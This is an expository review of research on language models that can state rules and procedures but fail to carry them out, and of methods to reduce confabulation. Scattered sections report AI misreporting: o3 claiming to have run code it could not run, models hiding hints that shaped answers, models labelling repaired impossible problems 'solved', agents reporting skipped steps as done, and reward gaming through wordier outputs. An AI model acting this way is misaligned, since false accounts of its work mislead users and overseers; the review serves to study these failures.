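*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. Each model defined a concept, such as a haiku or the sunk cost fallacy, and then had to decide whether examples fitted it, write an example of its own, and edit one. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then recognised that it did not.

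The models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. For those concepts, they failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. They got about 28% of the answers wrong when judging examples, but Mancoridis and colleagues doubled this to a published failure rate of 55% because guessing would get half the answers right.

Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages, and argue that no person who could give the definition would make such mistakes. A forum post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students often memorise definitions they cannot use, and that the study tested no people. This is a fair objection to the claim that the errors are inhuman, but it does not affect the finding that the models stated rules more reliably than they applied them. The post also halves all three failure rates, although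 the paper had doubled only the one for judging examples.

This result complicates the contrast between arbitrary and rule-determined content. A rule determines whether a poem fits a rhyme scheme, so a model that has learned the rule can in principle get every new poem right. But many web pages define rhyme schemes, and a model can recall a definition the same way it recalls a date. A correct definition is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned to use the rule.

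A model's success in applying a rule can also depend on how likely the correct answer is, even though the steps are the same. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4 decoded messages written in a simple code. It succeeded 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence, but 13% when it was an unlikely one. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, do much better on such tasks, but the likelihood of the message still affects their accuracy.

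### Cafés on a map

In *Scaffolding the Strategist*, Singh (2026) ran a similar comparison using the economist Harold Hotelling's model of competition. Two cafés each choose a location and a price, and each customer picks the café with the lower total of price and walking cost. If the walking cost rises with the square of the distance, the cafés do best by moving as far apart as possible. A language model can state this principle and still calculate the wrong price.

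Three of the questions required working backwards from market data, for example to infer a rival's costs from its prices. For each answer, GPT-5.2 judged separately whether the model had identified the right principle and whether it had carried it out correctly. Singh compared GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, using five kinds of prompt. Each percentage below comes from 27 answers:

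| Prompt | GPT-4.1-mini: identified | GPT-4.1-mini: carried out | GPT-5-mini: identified | GPT-5-mini: carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 29.6% | 0% | 37.0% | 18.5% |
| Commit to a framework first | 29.6% | 0% | 33.3% | 11.1% |
| Look for contradictions | 18.5% | 0% | 14.8% | 11.1% |
| State principles, predict, then decide | 33.3% | 3.7% | 25.9% | 25.9% |
| Argue against your own answer | 25.9% | 0% | 22.2% | 7.4% |

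GPT-4.1-mini carried out the right strategy in one of 135 answers. It usually failed to identify the right principle, so difficulty applying the principle explains only part of the result. The standard for success also seems to have been strict, because it averaged 5.8 out of 10 on the same three questions with the plain prompt.

Singh concludes that the fourth prompt closed the gap for GPT-5-mini, because the model's rates of identifying the principle and carrying it out were both 25.9%. But the study also reports a gap in 14.8% of the answers to that prompt. These figures would be consistent if four answers identified the principle without carrying it out and four others carried it out without identifying it. The two rates would then be equal even though the model often failed to apply the principle it had stated.

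### Do newer models close the gap?

GPT-5-mini applied principles far more often than GPT-4.1-mini, but reasoning did not help on every question. On a question about the type of walking cost, GPT-5-mini scored 4.2 out of 10 and GPT-4.1-mini scored 8.6. Singh found that GPT-5-mini performed the right check on the data but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

Results in the potemkin study were similarly mixed. Reasoning made the models more consistent but not reliably better at using a concept. Mancoridis and colleagues asked each model to produce an example or a counterexample of a concept and later to classify what it had produced. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, compared with about 2% for the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. But DeepSeek-R1 was worse at editing examples than DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason first, and about equally good at writing them.

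Chen and Qu (2026), in *InvestPhilBench*, tested more recent models on the decision procedures of well-known investors. Warren Buffett, for example, first asks whether he understands the business. He has said he does not understand pharmaceutical companies, so a model applying his procedure to one should reject it at once. A model that goes on to discuss the company's share price has failed, however good the discussion is.

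GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 0.77 out of 1 on the individual steps when reconstructing such procedures, but between 0.57 and 0.62 when applying them to new cases. Chen and Qu describe these results as preliminary, and the two scores come from different questions, so some of the gap may be due to difficulty. The problem barely showed in a broader score, because fluent explanations earned points.

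*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) measured a narrower gap in cancer medicine. In 3.1% to 9.1% of cases, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the final decision did not follow it. The gap was widest in cautious models, which sometimes listed an acceptable treatment and then asked for more information instead of choosing it. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest gap, partly because it committed to a treatment more readily, but that treatment was often wrong, so a small gap does not mean that a model makes good decisions.

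The gap between describing a procedure and carrying it out has narrowed in newer models but has not disappeared. The failures are mostly not confabulation, because a model can break a poem's rhyme scheme, or ask for more tests when assisting a doctor, without making anything up.

### Losing a value that is in the prompt

A model may fail to apply a rule because the rule is hard to use. Karim and colleagues removed this difficulty. In their simplest prompt, the model only has to copy a word. The prompt assigns the value "apple" to one label, adds filler text, assigns "banana" to a second label, and ends with a question about the first label's value.

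Karim and colleagues divide the errors into two kinds. In the first, the model produces punctuation or other text instead of one of the roughly 50 possible values. In the second, it gives one of the values, but the wrong one. With 256 tokens of filler, about two-thirds of the errors made by Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, were of the second kind.

When the model chose a wrong value, the right one was often still present inside the network. A probe of the final layer identified it 74% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing. With 512 tokens of filler, the probe's success rate fell to 39%. In a harder version, where the prompt gives one label several values in succession and asks for the first, the probe succeeded 35% of the time at the shorter distance and 12% at the longer one. So the model lost the value more often as the distance grew, in addition to failing to use values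 it had kept.

Karim and colleagues then repeated the correct assignment every 128 tokens. Qwen2.5-3B had answered none of 400 questions correctly with 1,024 tokens of filler, but it answered 399 correctly with the repetitions. Because the repetitions put the answer close to the question, this shows that distance caused the failure, not that the model had become better at searching a long text. The repetitions did not help one Llama model at 2,048 tokens on the harder version, because it had mostly stopped answering with any of the possible values.

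Most of these models had 2 or 3 billion parameters, and the tasks were artificial. Not every small model had the problem, since Gemma 2 2B got 99.5% of the simplest questions right at 256 tokens. Karim and colleagues do not claim that the same mechanism explains errors in ordinary long documents.

A wrong value in this test resembles misreading a line in a table. As with a slip in arithmetic, the model isn't filling a gap in its knowledge, because the prompt contained the answer and the network often still represented it. The error could still mislead a cook if a model's recipe gave the right oven temperature at the start and a different one at the end.

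### Departing from a workflow

Agents that talk to customers or operate tools have to follow a procedure over many turns. Burdisso and colleagues built DialFork to test whether software can detect when a conversation has deviated from its prescribed procedure. They did not measure how often models deviate on their own.

The researchers had two copies of an open model, Gemma 4 31B, play an agent and a customer, and kept 2,134 conversations in which the agent was told to follow the workflow. They then replayed each conversation and, at one of four points, secretly instructed the agent to commit one of four kinds of fault: switching to another workflow, skipping or repeating steps, pursuing a different goal, or obeying a conflicting rule, such as always replying with a question. This produced 16 faulty versions of each conversation.

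Burdisso and colleagues had thirty people rate a sample of conversations without knowing which were faulty. For the three kinds of fault that break the workflow, the average rating was 14 out of 100 when the fault began at the start and 58 when it began late, compared with 94 for normal conversations, so raters could recognise the departures. A measure that compared the order of conversational steps also ranked individual conversations better than measures of similarity in meaning did, as expected if the topic stays the same while the process goes wrong.

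Most of these faults can occur without a false statement, but skipping a step can lead to a false report. In one example, the agent says the viewing is booked before asking which flat the customer wants to see.

Badave and colleagues studied faults that arose without such instructions. They collected 225 records of agents doing industrial maintenance work, such as retrieving sensor readings, finding anomalies and creating work orders. The records cover 42 tasks and six model configurations. Human reviewers found at least one hallucination in 68.3% of the records, with rates from 52.4% to 81.0% depending on the model.

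Badave and colleagues attribute 38.5% of the failures to procedural hallucination, a category that covers steps the agents skipped or put in the wrong order as well as steps they invented. Nearly half of the faulty records contained more than one type of hallucination. An agent that skips a sensor check and then reports its result has made two errors, and a repair team would want to distinguish them because the reported result hides the skipped check.

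The overall rate is also uncertain. A language model used to judge the same records flagged hallucinations in 79.1% of them, but it agreed only moderately with the human reviewers (a kappa of 0.456, where 1 is perfect agreement).

### The dispute over long puzzles

A public dispute began in 2025 over whether models can carry out a long procedure. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles that become harder as pieces are added. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 8 disks need 255 moves and 10 disks need 1,023.

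The models, which included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved the small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero as the puzzles grew. As they approached that point, they also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. When the prompt supplied the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi and for a puzzle with jumping checkers, the models still failed at about the same size, even though they only had to follow instructions.

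Occasional errors can explain part of such a decline. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete 255 moves without error about 77% of the time, 1,023 moves about 36%, and the 4,095 moves for 12 disks about 2%. But a constant error rate does not fit all the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks, yet went wrong before move 50 with 12.

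Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the tests had mistaken practical limits for failures of reasoning. The reply makes three main points:

- **Length.** Long solutions risk exceeding the number of tokens a model can produce, and one model explained that it was stopping to keep its answer from getting too long.
- **Impossible puzzles.** In a river-crossing puzzle, no solution exists for six or more pairs of people with a boat that holds three, yet the test counted every answer to those puzzles as a failure.
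- **Programs.** When Lawsen asked for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, the models nearly always wrote a correct one, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

The second point is correct, and *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also criticises the use of unsolvable starting positions. But the point does not apply to the other puzzles, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed the river crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

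The first point, about token limits, explains less than it seems to. Lawsen estimates ten tokens per move, so a 64,000-token limit leaves room for a full solution with 12 disks, but Lawsen concedes that most models failed before nine. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with a 30,000-token limit and found that the models never reached it. A model could still have cut its answer short, as Lawsen suggests, so these results rule out only the hard limit as the cause of failure.

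The programs in the reply show that the models knew the method well enough to describe it to a computer, but not that they could follow it themselves, which is what Shojaee and colleagues had tested. Whether the failure counts as a lack of reasoning depends on whether reasoning includes carrying out hundreds of moves by hand, which few people could do without pencil and paper.

A later experiment separated task length from step difficulty. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the correct strategy and asked for one move at a time, each in a fresh prompt that showed only the current position. This removed any reason to stop early. In the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate stayed at or below 8% on every move with up to 12 disks.

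Errors followed a different pattern in the checkers puzzle, where the player swaps a row of red checkers with a row of blue ones by sliding and jumping. The models made almost no errors on most moves but were wrong more than half the time on a few. This happened to o4-mini from 12 checkers of each colour and to GPT-5.2 with 15. Asking several times and taking the most common answer did not fix these errors, because the models kept making the same mistake. Different models also struggled with different moves, so the difficulty of the moves alone does not explain the errors.

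o4-mini solved 76% of the puzzles with 13 checkers of each colour when it worked out several moves ahead before committing to one, and none when it chose each move in isolation. Both o4-mini and GPT-5.2 ran at a low reasoning setting, so the thresholds may be higher at other settings. The result suggests that Shojaee and colleagues were right that models can fail to follow a procedure they have been given. But the failures cluster at particular steps, and organising the work differently can prevent many of them.

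An illegal move in a puzzle is a slip rather than a confabulation, because the prompt supplies the rules, the strategy and the position. Accuracy in these tests is therefore little evidence of whether models invent steps. It does show why we shouldn't assume that a model can complete a long procedure unaided because it can describe it correctly.

### False reports of what a model did

A language model can claim to have carried out a step when it has not. In 2025, the research group Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code to get an answer, although it had no tool for running code. These claims closely fit the definition of confabulation because the model described specific events that had not happened and gave no sign of doubt.

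Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had found a sum by carrying the one, but its internal activity showed two parallel paths. This is a different kind of false report, because the sum was right.

A model's written reasoning can also leave out something that influenced its answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues gave models questions with a hint at the answer and found in 2025 that the models often followed the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. A model confabulates if it gives a reason that played no part in its answer, but leaving out the hint is not confabulation by itself. Karim and colleagues developed an audit that checks whether the evidence cited in each step of a written argument supports that step, but they warn that a model could pass by writing a sound justification after choosing its answer.

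The most recent study, Yang and Wang's *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), tested whether models admit that a task cannot be done. It tested 14 models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair had a solution, and the other had a changed value or assumption that made it physically impossible. In one impossible problem, the mechanics of a loaded beam on a bed implied that its left end would rise by 3.49 mm, but the problem stated that a gauge had measured it moving down by 2.84 mm. Models had to end every answer with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt did not warn them that a problem might be flawed.

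Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol each rejected all 30 impossible problems. Three other recent models, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5, failed to reject 12 of their combined 90. The models pointed out the flaw in all 12 answers, but in 11 they then solved a corrected version of the problem and reported the original as "solved".

Someone who reads one of these answers in full learns that the problem was flawed, so the answer as a whole is not a confabulation. But the status is misleading on its own, and five of the 11 answers disclosed the correction only in their prose, outside the structured part that a program would process. The labels may also have contributed, because neither "solved" nor "cannot solve" describes a problem that the model has repaired. When Yang and Wang replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the defect, three of four models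 rejected significantly more of the impossible problems. Three of the four also solved fewer of the valid ones.

Some older models came closer to confabulation. In eight of its misses, Claude Opus 4.8 stated the flaw, but in five of those it still gave numbers for a state that could not exist, such as the forces remaining in a beam under a load that would already have made it collapse. On 14 of the 30 problems, Claude Sonnet 5 ran a check that exposed the flaw but misread the result, in one case as proof that the beam had stayed in contact with the bed. Language models sorted these answers into types and no human checked the sorting, though separate numerical tests confirmed which answers fitted a corrected problem.

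### Self-reports and the clinical sense of the word

In medicine, confabulation mostly concerns what patients say about their own past. This is one reason to think that, of a model's errors, false reports about itself resemble confabulation most closely. A false report of having run code is about the model's own actions, whereas an invented birthday is about somebody else. Among the errors that Badave and colleagues count, the closest parallel is an agent's reference to an earlier result that never existed.

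Another parallel comes from a patient whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken claw to his speaking hemisphere and a snow scene to the other. He picked out a picture of a chicken with one hand and a shovel with the other. Asked about the shovel, he said it was for cleaning out the chicken shed. The hemisphere that answered had not seen the snow, so it gave a sensible reason based on what it did know. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of its addition is similar if the part of the network that produces the explanation has no access to how the sum was calculated. People usually explain addition as carrying the one, and the model was trained on many such explanations.

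The comparison with amnesia is questionable because a patient has lost access to experiences they had, whereas a model may never have formed a record of its calculation. The question "how did you do that?" may also work as a request for the standard method, which the model gives correctly. If so, the model's mistake is to explain how the arithmetic is done when the user asked how the model did it.

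False claims about using tools also differ from clinical confabulation because a patient cannot check the missing memory, whereas an agent often has the log of its actions in front of it when it claims to have completed a step. Good faith is also hard to establish, since bluffing and a failure of memory look the same in the output. If training rewards answers that sound thorough, a model could learn to claim that it has checked its work because such claims score well, which would be more like bluffing.

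The analogy with clinical confabulation is therefore strongest when a model describes its internal calculations and weakest when its claims contradict a log it can read. An invented biography falls between these because it also fills a real gap in what the model knows, but the gap does not concern the model's own past.

Confabulated self-reports also differ from other confabulations because more ordinary training text cannot supply the missing information. A model can learn a birthday if its training data repeats it often enough, but no web page records how that model added 36 and 59 or whether it ran a particular program this morning. Researchers can check a claim about tool use against a log, but to check an account of an internal calculation, they have to trace the calculation itself.

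## Methods for reducing confabulated facts and steps

No training set will contain every birthday, menu name and legal waiting period, so models will always have gaps. Developers can train a model to respond "I don't know" when it lacks information, look for signs of uncertainty in its answers, give it text that contains the missing information, or check its output. Researchers have tested most of these methods on short-answer questions, but few on written instructions.

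### Rewarding "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On those tests, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a better expected score than declining. They propose that each question state a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If a model's answer has a probability q of being right, its expected score is

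q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero exactly when the model's confidence q is greater than the threshold t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper misprints this as 2). A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 70%, it can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points and should decline. The proposal also covers procedures, since Kalai and colleagues want to add thresholds to SWE-bench, which tests whether a model's software repairs work.

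Developers can also use such a rule as a training reward. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a fixed penalty of 1 point, which corresponds to t = 0.5. The model produces a group of answers to each question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. On four sets of factual questions, this training cut the wrong answers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 53.1% to 20.5%, while right answers fell only from 32.1% to 31.0%. Training that rewarded only right answers raised them to 36.7% but also raised wrong answers to 63.3%.

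A fixed penalty can also make a model refuse every question. *KARL* (2026) explains that many groups early in training contain only wrong answers and refusals, and in those groups refusing always scores higher. Once every answer in a group is a refusal, they all score the same, so the group provides no training signal. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this kind of collapse and presents it as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal.

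A fixed penalty also makes the model equally cautious for every user. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to train one model to follow any threshold t stated in the prompt, by varying t at random and using the t/(1 − t) penalty. The model's behavior changed little with the threshold, and it declined too often even at t = 0, where it should always have answered.

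He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced the failure to a step in the training method that divides each answer's distance from the group's average score by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group contains four wrong answers and four refusals, with refusals scoring 0. At a threshold of t = 0.5, the wrong answers score −1, so the average is −0.5 and every answer is 0.5 away from it. At t = 0.9, the wrong answers score −9, so the average is −4.5 and every answer is 4.5 away. The standard deviation is also 0.5 in the first case and 4.5 in the second, so after the division every distance is 1 and the training signal is the same for both thresholds.

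He and colleagues removed the division. To keep training stable, they also gradually shrank the rewards at high thresholds. A model with 4 billion parameters learned to decline more questions as the stated threshold rose, from about 19% of questions at a threshold of 10% to 49% at a threshold of 90%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered, averaged over eight tests of mathematics, facts and science, rose from about 68% to 81%, which was still below the 90% threshold.

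The results for a 30-billion-parameter model show where the method works best. The shortfall in the table is the number of percentage points by which accuracy fell below the target, averaged over targets from 0% to 90%:

| Test | Accuracy when the model must answer | Shortfall after ordinary training | Shortfall after training with targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 27.3% | 22.1 | 0.0 |
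| HotpotQA (facts) | 66.6% | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| AA-Omniscience (facts) | 20.0% | 26.5 | 20.9 |
| SimpleQA Verified (facts) | 8.3% | 37.2 | 36.8 |

AIME and AA-Omniscience were about equally hard for the model, but it learned to decline at the right times only on AIME. This may be because it was trained on mathematics problems and HotpotQA questions, so the other factual questions were less familiar. On SimpleQA Verified, the model could not answer the vast majority of questions, so it would also have had to pick out the few it could.

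Wu and colleagues had more success when the model gave its confidence, p, with each answer. The reward was 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when p equals q. A model with a 30% chance of being right scores an average of 0.09 if it reports 30%, but −0.27 if it reports 90%.

They trained a 4-billion-parameter model this way on mathematics alone. On hard mathematics problems, the model then had a 90% chance of giving a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one, compared with 79% for a model trained only to be right. Random confidence scores would give 50%. On factual questions from SimpleQA, the figure was 70%, compared with 56% for the original model. The ability to recognise doubtful answers therefore carried over from mathematics to facts, although the model still answered only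 about 6% of the factual questions correctly.

### Declining one step or the whole procedure

These studies score one final answer per question, so the model either answers or declines. But a set of instructions can have one doubtful step while the rest are reliable. If a model is 95% sure of each of ten steps and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. If the model must be at least 75% sure to answer, it should decline to give the whole procedure, even though no single step would need a warning.

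Whether a model should withhold an answer or mark part of it as uncertain depends on where the doubt lies. Suppose a model is 99% sure of each of nine steps in a recipe and 50% sure of the oven temperature. The whole recipe has only about a 46% chance of being right, but refusing to give it would withhold nine good steps. Marking the temperature as uncertain lets the cook know what to look up. For a drug dose, a warning may not be enough, because a reader in a hurry could still follow the number.

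Wu and colleagues studied how to handle doubtful steps in written solutions to math problems. They found that replacing a doubtful step with "I don't know" often made the solution incoherent, because later steps depended on it. They instead kept the full solution, had the model attach a confidence level to each step, and highlighted the steps that fell below the user's threshold.

The training data showed only whether the final answer was right, so training required combining the confidences for the steps into one number. Multiplying them can hide overconfidence about individual steps. If a model gives each of ten steps in a wrong solution a confidence of 80%, the product is 11%, which is reasonable for the solution even though 80% is too high for a faulty step. Using the lowest confidence instead encourages the model to find the weakest step. After training with this method, a correct step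 had a 79% chance of receiving a higher confidence than an incorrect one, compared with 74% after training with multiplication and 62% before training. GPT-5 judged which steps were correct.

Household and technical instructions would be a harder test, because errors there include missing steps, and a model cannot assign low confidence to a step it has left out. The scoring would also have to change, because How2Bench counts refusals and severe vagueness as failures. A model that is unsure of a cooking time may therefore score higher by guessing than by leaving it out, which is the same incentive Kalai and colleagues criticise in tests of facts.

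A procedure can still be usable when it leaves out a value. Two models passed the apartment-sale task without stating the length of the waiting period. A seller can look up a legal waiting period, but a cook may have no way to find a missing time for a particular recipe.

### Detecting doubt by asking again

Another approach is to ask a model the same question several times and see whether its answers agree. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) asked a model which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets. It sometimes named the correct mutant form of the protein and sometimes a different one, which suggests that it was guessing.

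Their method collects ten answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. It then calculates the semantic entropy:

entropy = −Σ P(C) ln P(C)

P(C) is the share of answers in group C, and the sum runs over all the groups. The entropy is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing, about 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings, and about 2.30 if all ten mean different things.

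Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on four sets of factual questions and one set of mathematical word problems. On average, a wrong answer had a higher entropy than a right one 79% of the time. When they didn't group answers by meaning, the figure was 69%.

The method detects only errors that vary between attempts, which are the only errors Farquhar and colleagues call "confabulation". It misses false answers that the model repeats every time. These are common in code, where models often invent the same package name on every attempt.

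Agreement is a weaker signal for procedures because several different answers can be right. Suppose four of a model's ten lentil recipes soak the lentils, three simmer them without soaking and three use a pressure cooker. The entropy is about 1.09, higher than for an even split between a true and a false date, but all ten recipes may work. Small differences in precision can also raise the entropy. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, the method treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers, and it could also separate "overnight" from "eight hours".

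Longer texts cause a further problem because a model that rewrites one sentence may change the subject. For short biographies, Farquhar and colleagues therefore extracted individual claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, asked the model those questions, and compared its answers. The same approach could check the arbitrary values in a recipe by asking separately for each time and temperature, but it would not reveal a step that every version left out.

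When a model's answers are programs, researchers can compare what the programs do. In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) found that the usual tools for comparing meaning put most programs in one group, even when they behaved differently. Asking a language model whether two programs would always give the same output worked much better. With this method, a correct Python program had an 83% to 87% chance of receiving a higher confidence score than an incorrect one, depending on the model that wrote it.

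*Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) instead runs the programs on test inputs and groups programs that produce identical outputs. Nobody can test ten recipes this easily, so a language model would have to judge whether they lead to the same result.

Uncertainty about the next word is also ambiguous in step-by-step reasoning. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that a model with high uncertainty may be usefully exploring alternatives, while one with low uncertainty may have settled too early on a wrong path.

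### Supplying the missing text

Retrieval finds relevant text and adds it to the prompt, so the model has less arbitrary content to recall. It can help with both facts and procedures. On HalluHard, for example, web search reduced GPT-5.2's errors in research questions and in programming. But the retrieved text may not fit the procedure the model is supposed to follow.

Jiang and colleagues tested this with a benchmark called SourceClash, which contains 1,271 tasks from ten fields, including cooking, finance and medicine. For each task they kept the instructions and the set of possible answers the same and varied only what else the prompt contained. The averages for nine models were as follows:

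| Contents of the prompt | Valid answers |
|---|---|
| Procedure, with retrieved text that restates it | 78.2% |
| Procedure, with retrieved text that adds compatible information | 72.8% |
| Procedure alone | 32.7% |
| Procedure, with retrieved text that partly conflicts with it | 25.7% |
| Retrieved text alone | 1.4% |

Valid answers were about 50 points less common with conflicting text than with agreeing text, but only 7 points less common than with the procedure alone. For two large open models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, valid answers were slightly more common with conflicting text than with no retrieved text. Most of the 50-point gap therefore came from the agreeing text improving answers. Some of that improvement may be due to the scoring, which requires some terms and forbids others, because agreeing text can supply a required term that a model would otherwise leave out.

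About two-thirds of the models' answers were invalid even when no text conflicted with the procedure, so the models did not necessarily follow the conflicting text whenever they gave an invalid answer.

Jiang and colleagues also looked for the effect inside four open models. The difference between the runs with agreeing and conflicting text usually peaked within the first few tokens of the answer. Within attention, this difference could come from the weights, which determine which earlier words the model draws on, or from the values, which are the information those words pass forward. Copying only the values from the agreeing run into the conflicting run recovered 65% to 83% of the effect of copying both, while copying only the weights recovered 9% to 15%.

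When the researchers changed the values and let the models finish their answers, the share of valid answers rose by 5.9 points in Llama-3-8B and 5.5 points in Qwen3-14B. Random changes had almost no effect. The gain is small compared with the gap of nearly 60 points between agreeing and conflicting text in these two models, and the method requires access to the network's internal activity.

A simpler remedy might be to repeat the relevant rule next to the question, since repeating an assigned value helped the small models in Karim and colleagues' copying test.

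### Training models to write instructions that work

A model can have all the necessary information and still leave out a step. Chang and colleagues tried to reduce such failures by using critical-failure scoring as a reward for reinforcement learning. They took 100,000 procedures with little similarity to the test set and had each model write eight versions of the instructions for each goal. Versions that their small judge passed became more likely. The table shows the pass rates before and after training according to that judge and two others:

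| Model | Judge used in training | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.3% → 43.5% | 27.1% → 36.3% | 15.7% → 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.5% → 48.6% | 32.6% → 41.4% | 20.1% → 28.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 27.3% → 37.9% | 20.6% → 31.7% | 13.5% → 20.3% |

The gains were 10 to 13 points according to the judge used in training and 7 to 11 points according to the others, so the models had learned more than how to score well with one judge. Their average scores on 12 other tests, including mathematics and programming, changed by about one point at most.

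The reward also included a term to keep answers close in length to the reference procedure. Without it, the two Qwen models wrote answers 34% and 53% longer than the references, and their scores rose to 54.4% and 67.0%. The higher score, from Qwen3-8B, almost equalled GPT-5's 68.0% on the same test. Chang and colleagues treat the extra gain as gaming, because they had already found that making instructions wordier could raise their score even when the rewriting was meant to add no information. Some of the extra words may still have supplied missing times or temperatures.

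Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate the reference procedures, lowered pass rates by 1 to 8 points in models that had already had post-training. Chang and colleagues suggest that imitation rewards a model for reproducing one particular text, although many other versions would work. The models' answers also became shorter, which may have lowered their scores because the judge tends to favour longer ones. Another possible cause is that the references contained details the models did not know, since Dang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can increase factual errors.

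Reinforcement learning seems to have taught general habits more than the details of particular procedures. When Chang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on procedures from science, mathematics and technology, its overall pass rate rose by 9.4 points and its pass rate on food and dining rose by 7.5 points. Training on all topics raised the overall pass rate by 10.1 points. Science procedures can teach a model to include every necessary step and state the conditions for each, though they are unlikely to teach it cooking times.

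It is unclear whether this training reduced confabulation. A model can pass more often by leaving out fewer steps while inventing just as many details. The reward may encourage invented details, because it counts severe vagueness as a failure but not harmless false details. To find out, researchers would have to count false details separately before and after training.

### Checking by execution

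Software can check some procedures. A package manager fails if a program requires a package that does not exist, and many compilers reject a call to an undefined function. These checks catch an invented name, unless an attacker has already registered a package under it.

Tests go further by running a program on chosen inputs and comparing its outputs with the correct ones. They can still miss errors. A sorting program that stops one item too early will pass if the last item in every test list is already in the right place. Bouchard and colleagues point out that good tests are not always available and that automatically generated ones may not cover the cases where a program fails.

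A proof checker verifies every step of a mathematical argument written in a formal language such as Lean. It would catch a sign error, for example, because it accepts only steps that follow from earlier ones. However, it cannot check whether the formal statement matches the problem people wanted to solve, or whether the written explanation matches the formal proof.

Most everyday instructions have no such checker, because no program can cook a recipe, replace a tap or sell a share in an apartment to see whether the steps work. Scientists can test a laboratory protocol, but this takes time and materials, and nobody can ethically test doubtful first-aid advice on a patient. A missing step in a property sale may go unnoticed until someone brings a legal challenge afterwards.

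Software can often check parts of a procedure. A calculator can confirm the quantities in a recipe scaled up for twelve people, a script can open a program and test whether a menu item exists, and a legal database can supply the length of a waiting period. These checks cover many of the arbitrary details that models are most likely to invent, but they do not show whether a necessary step is missing or whether the steps are in a workable order.
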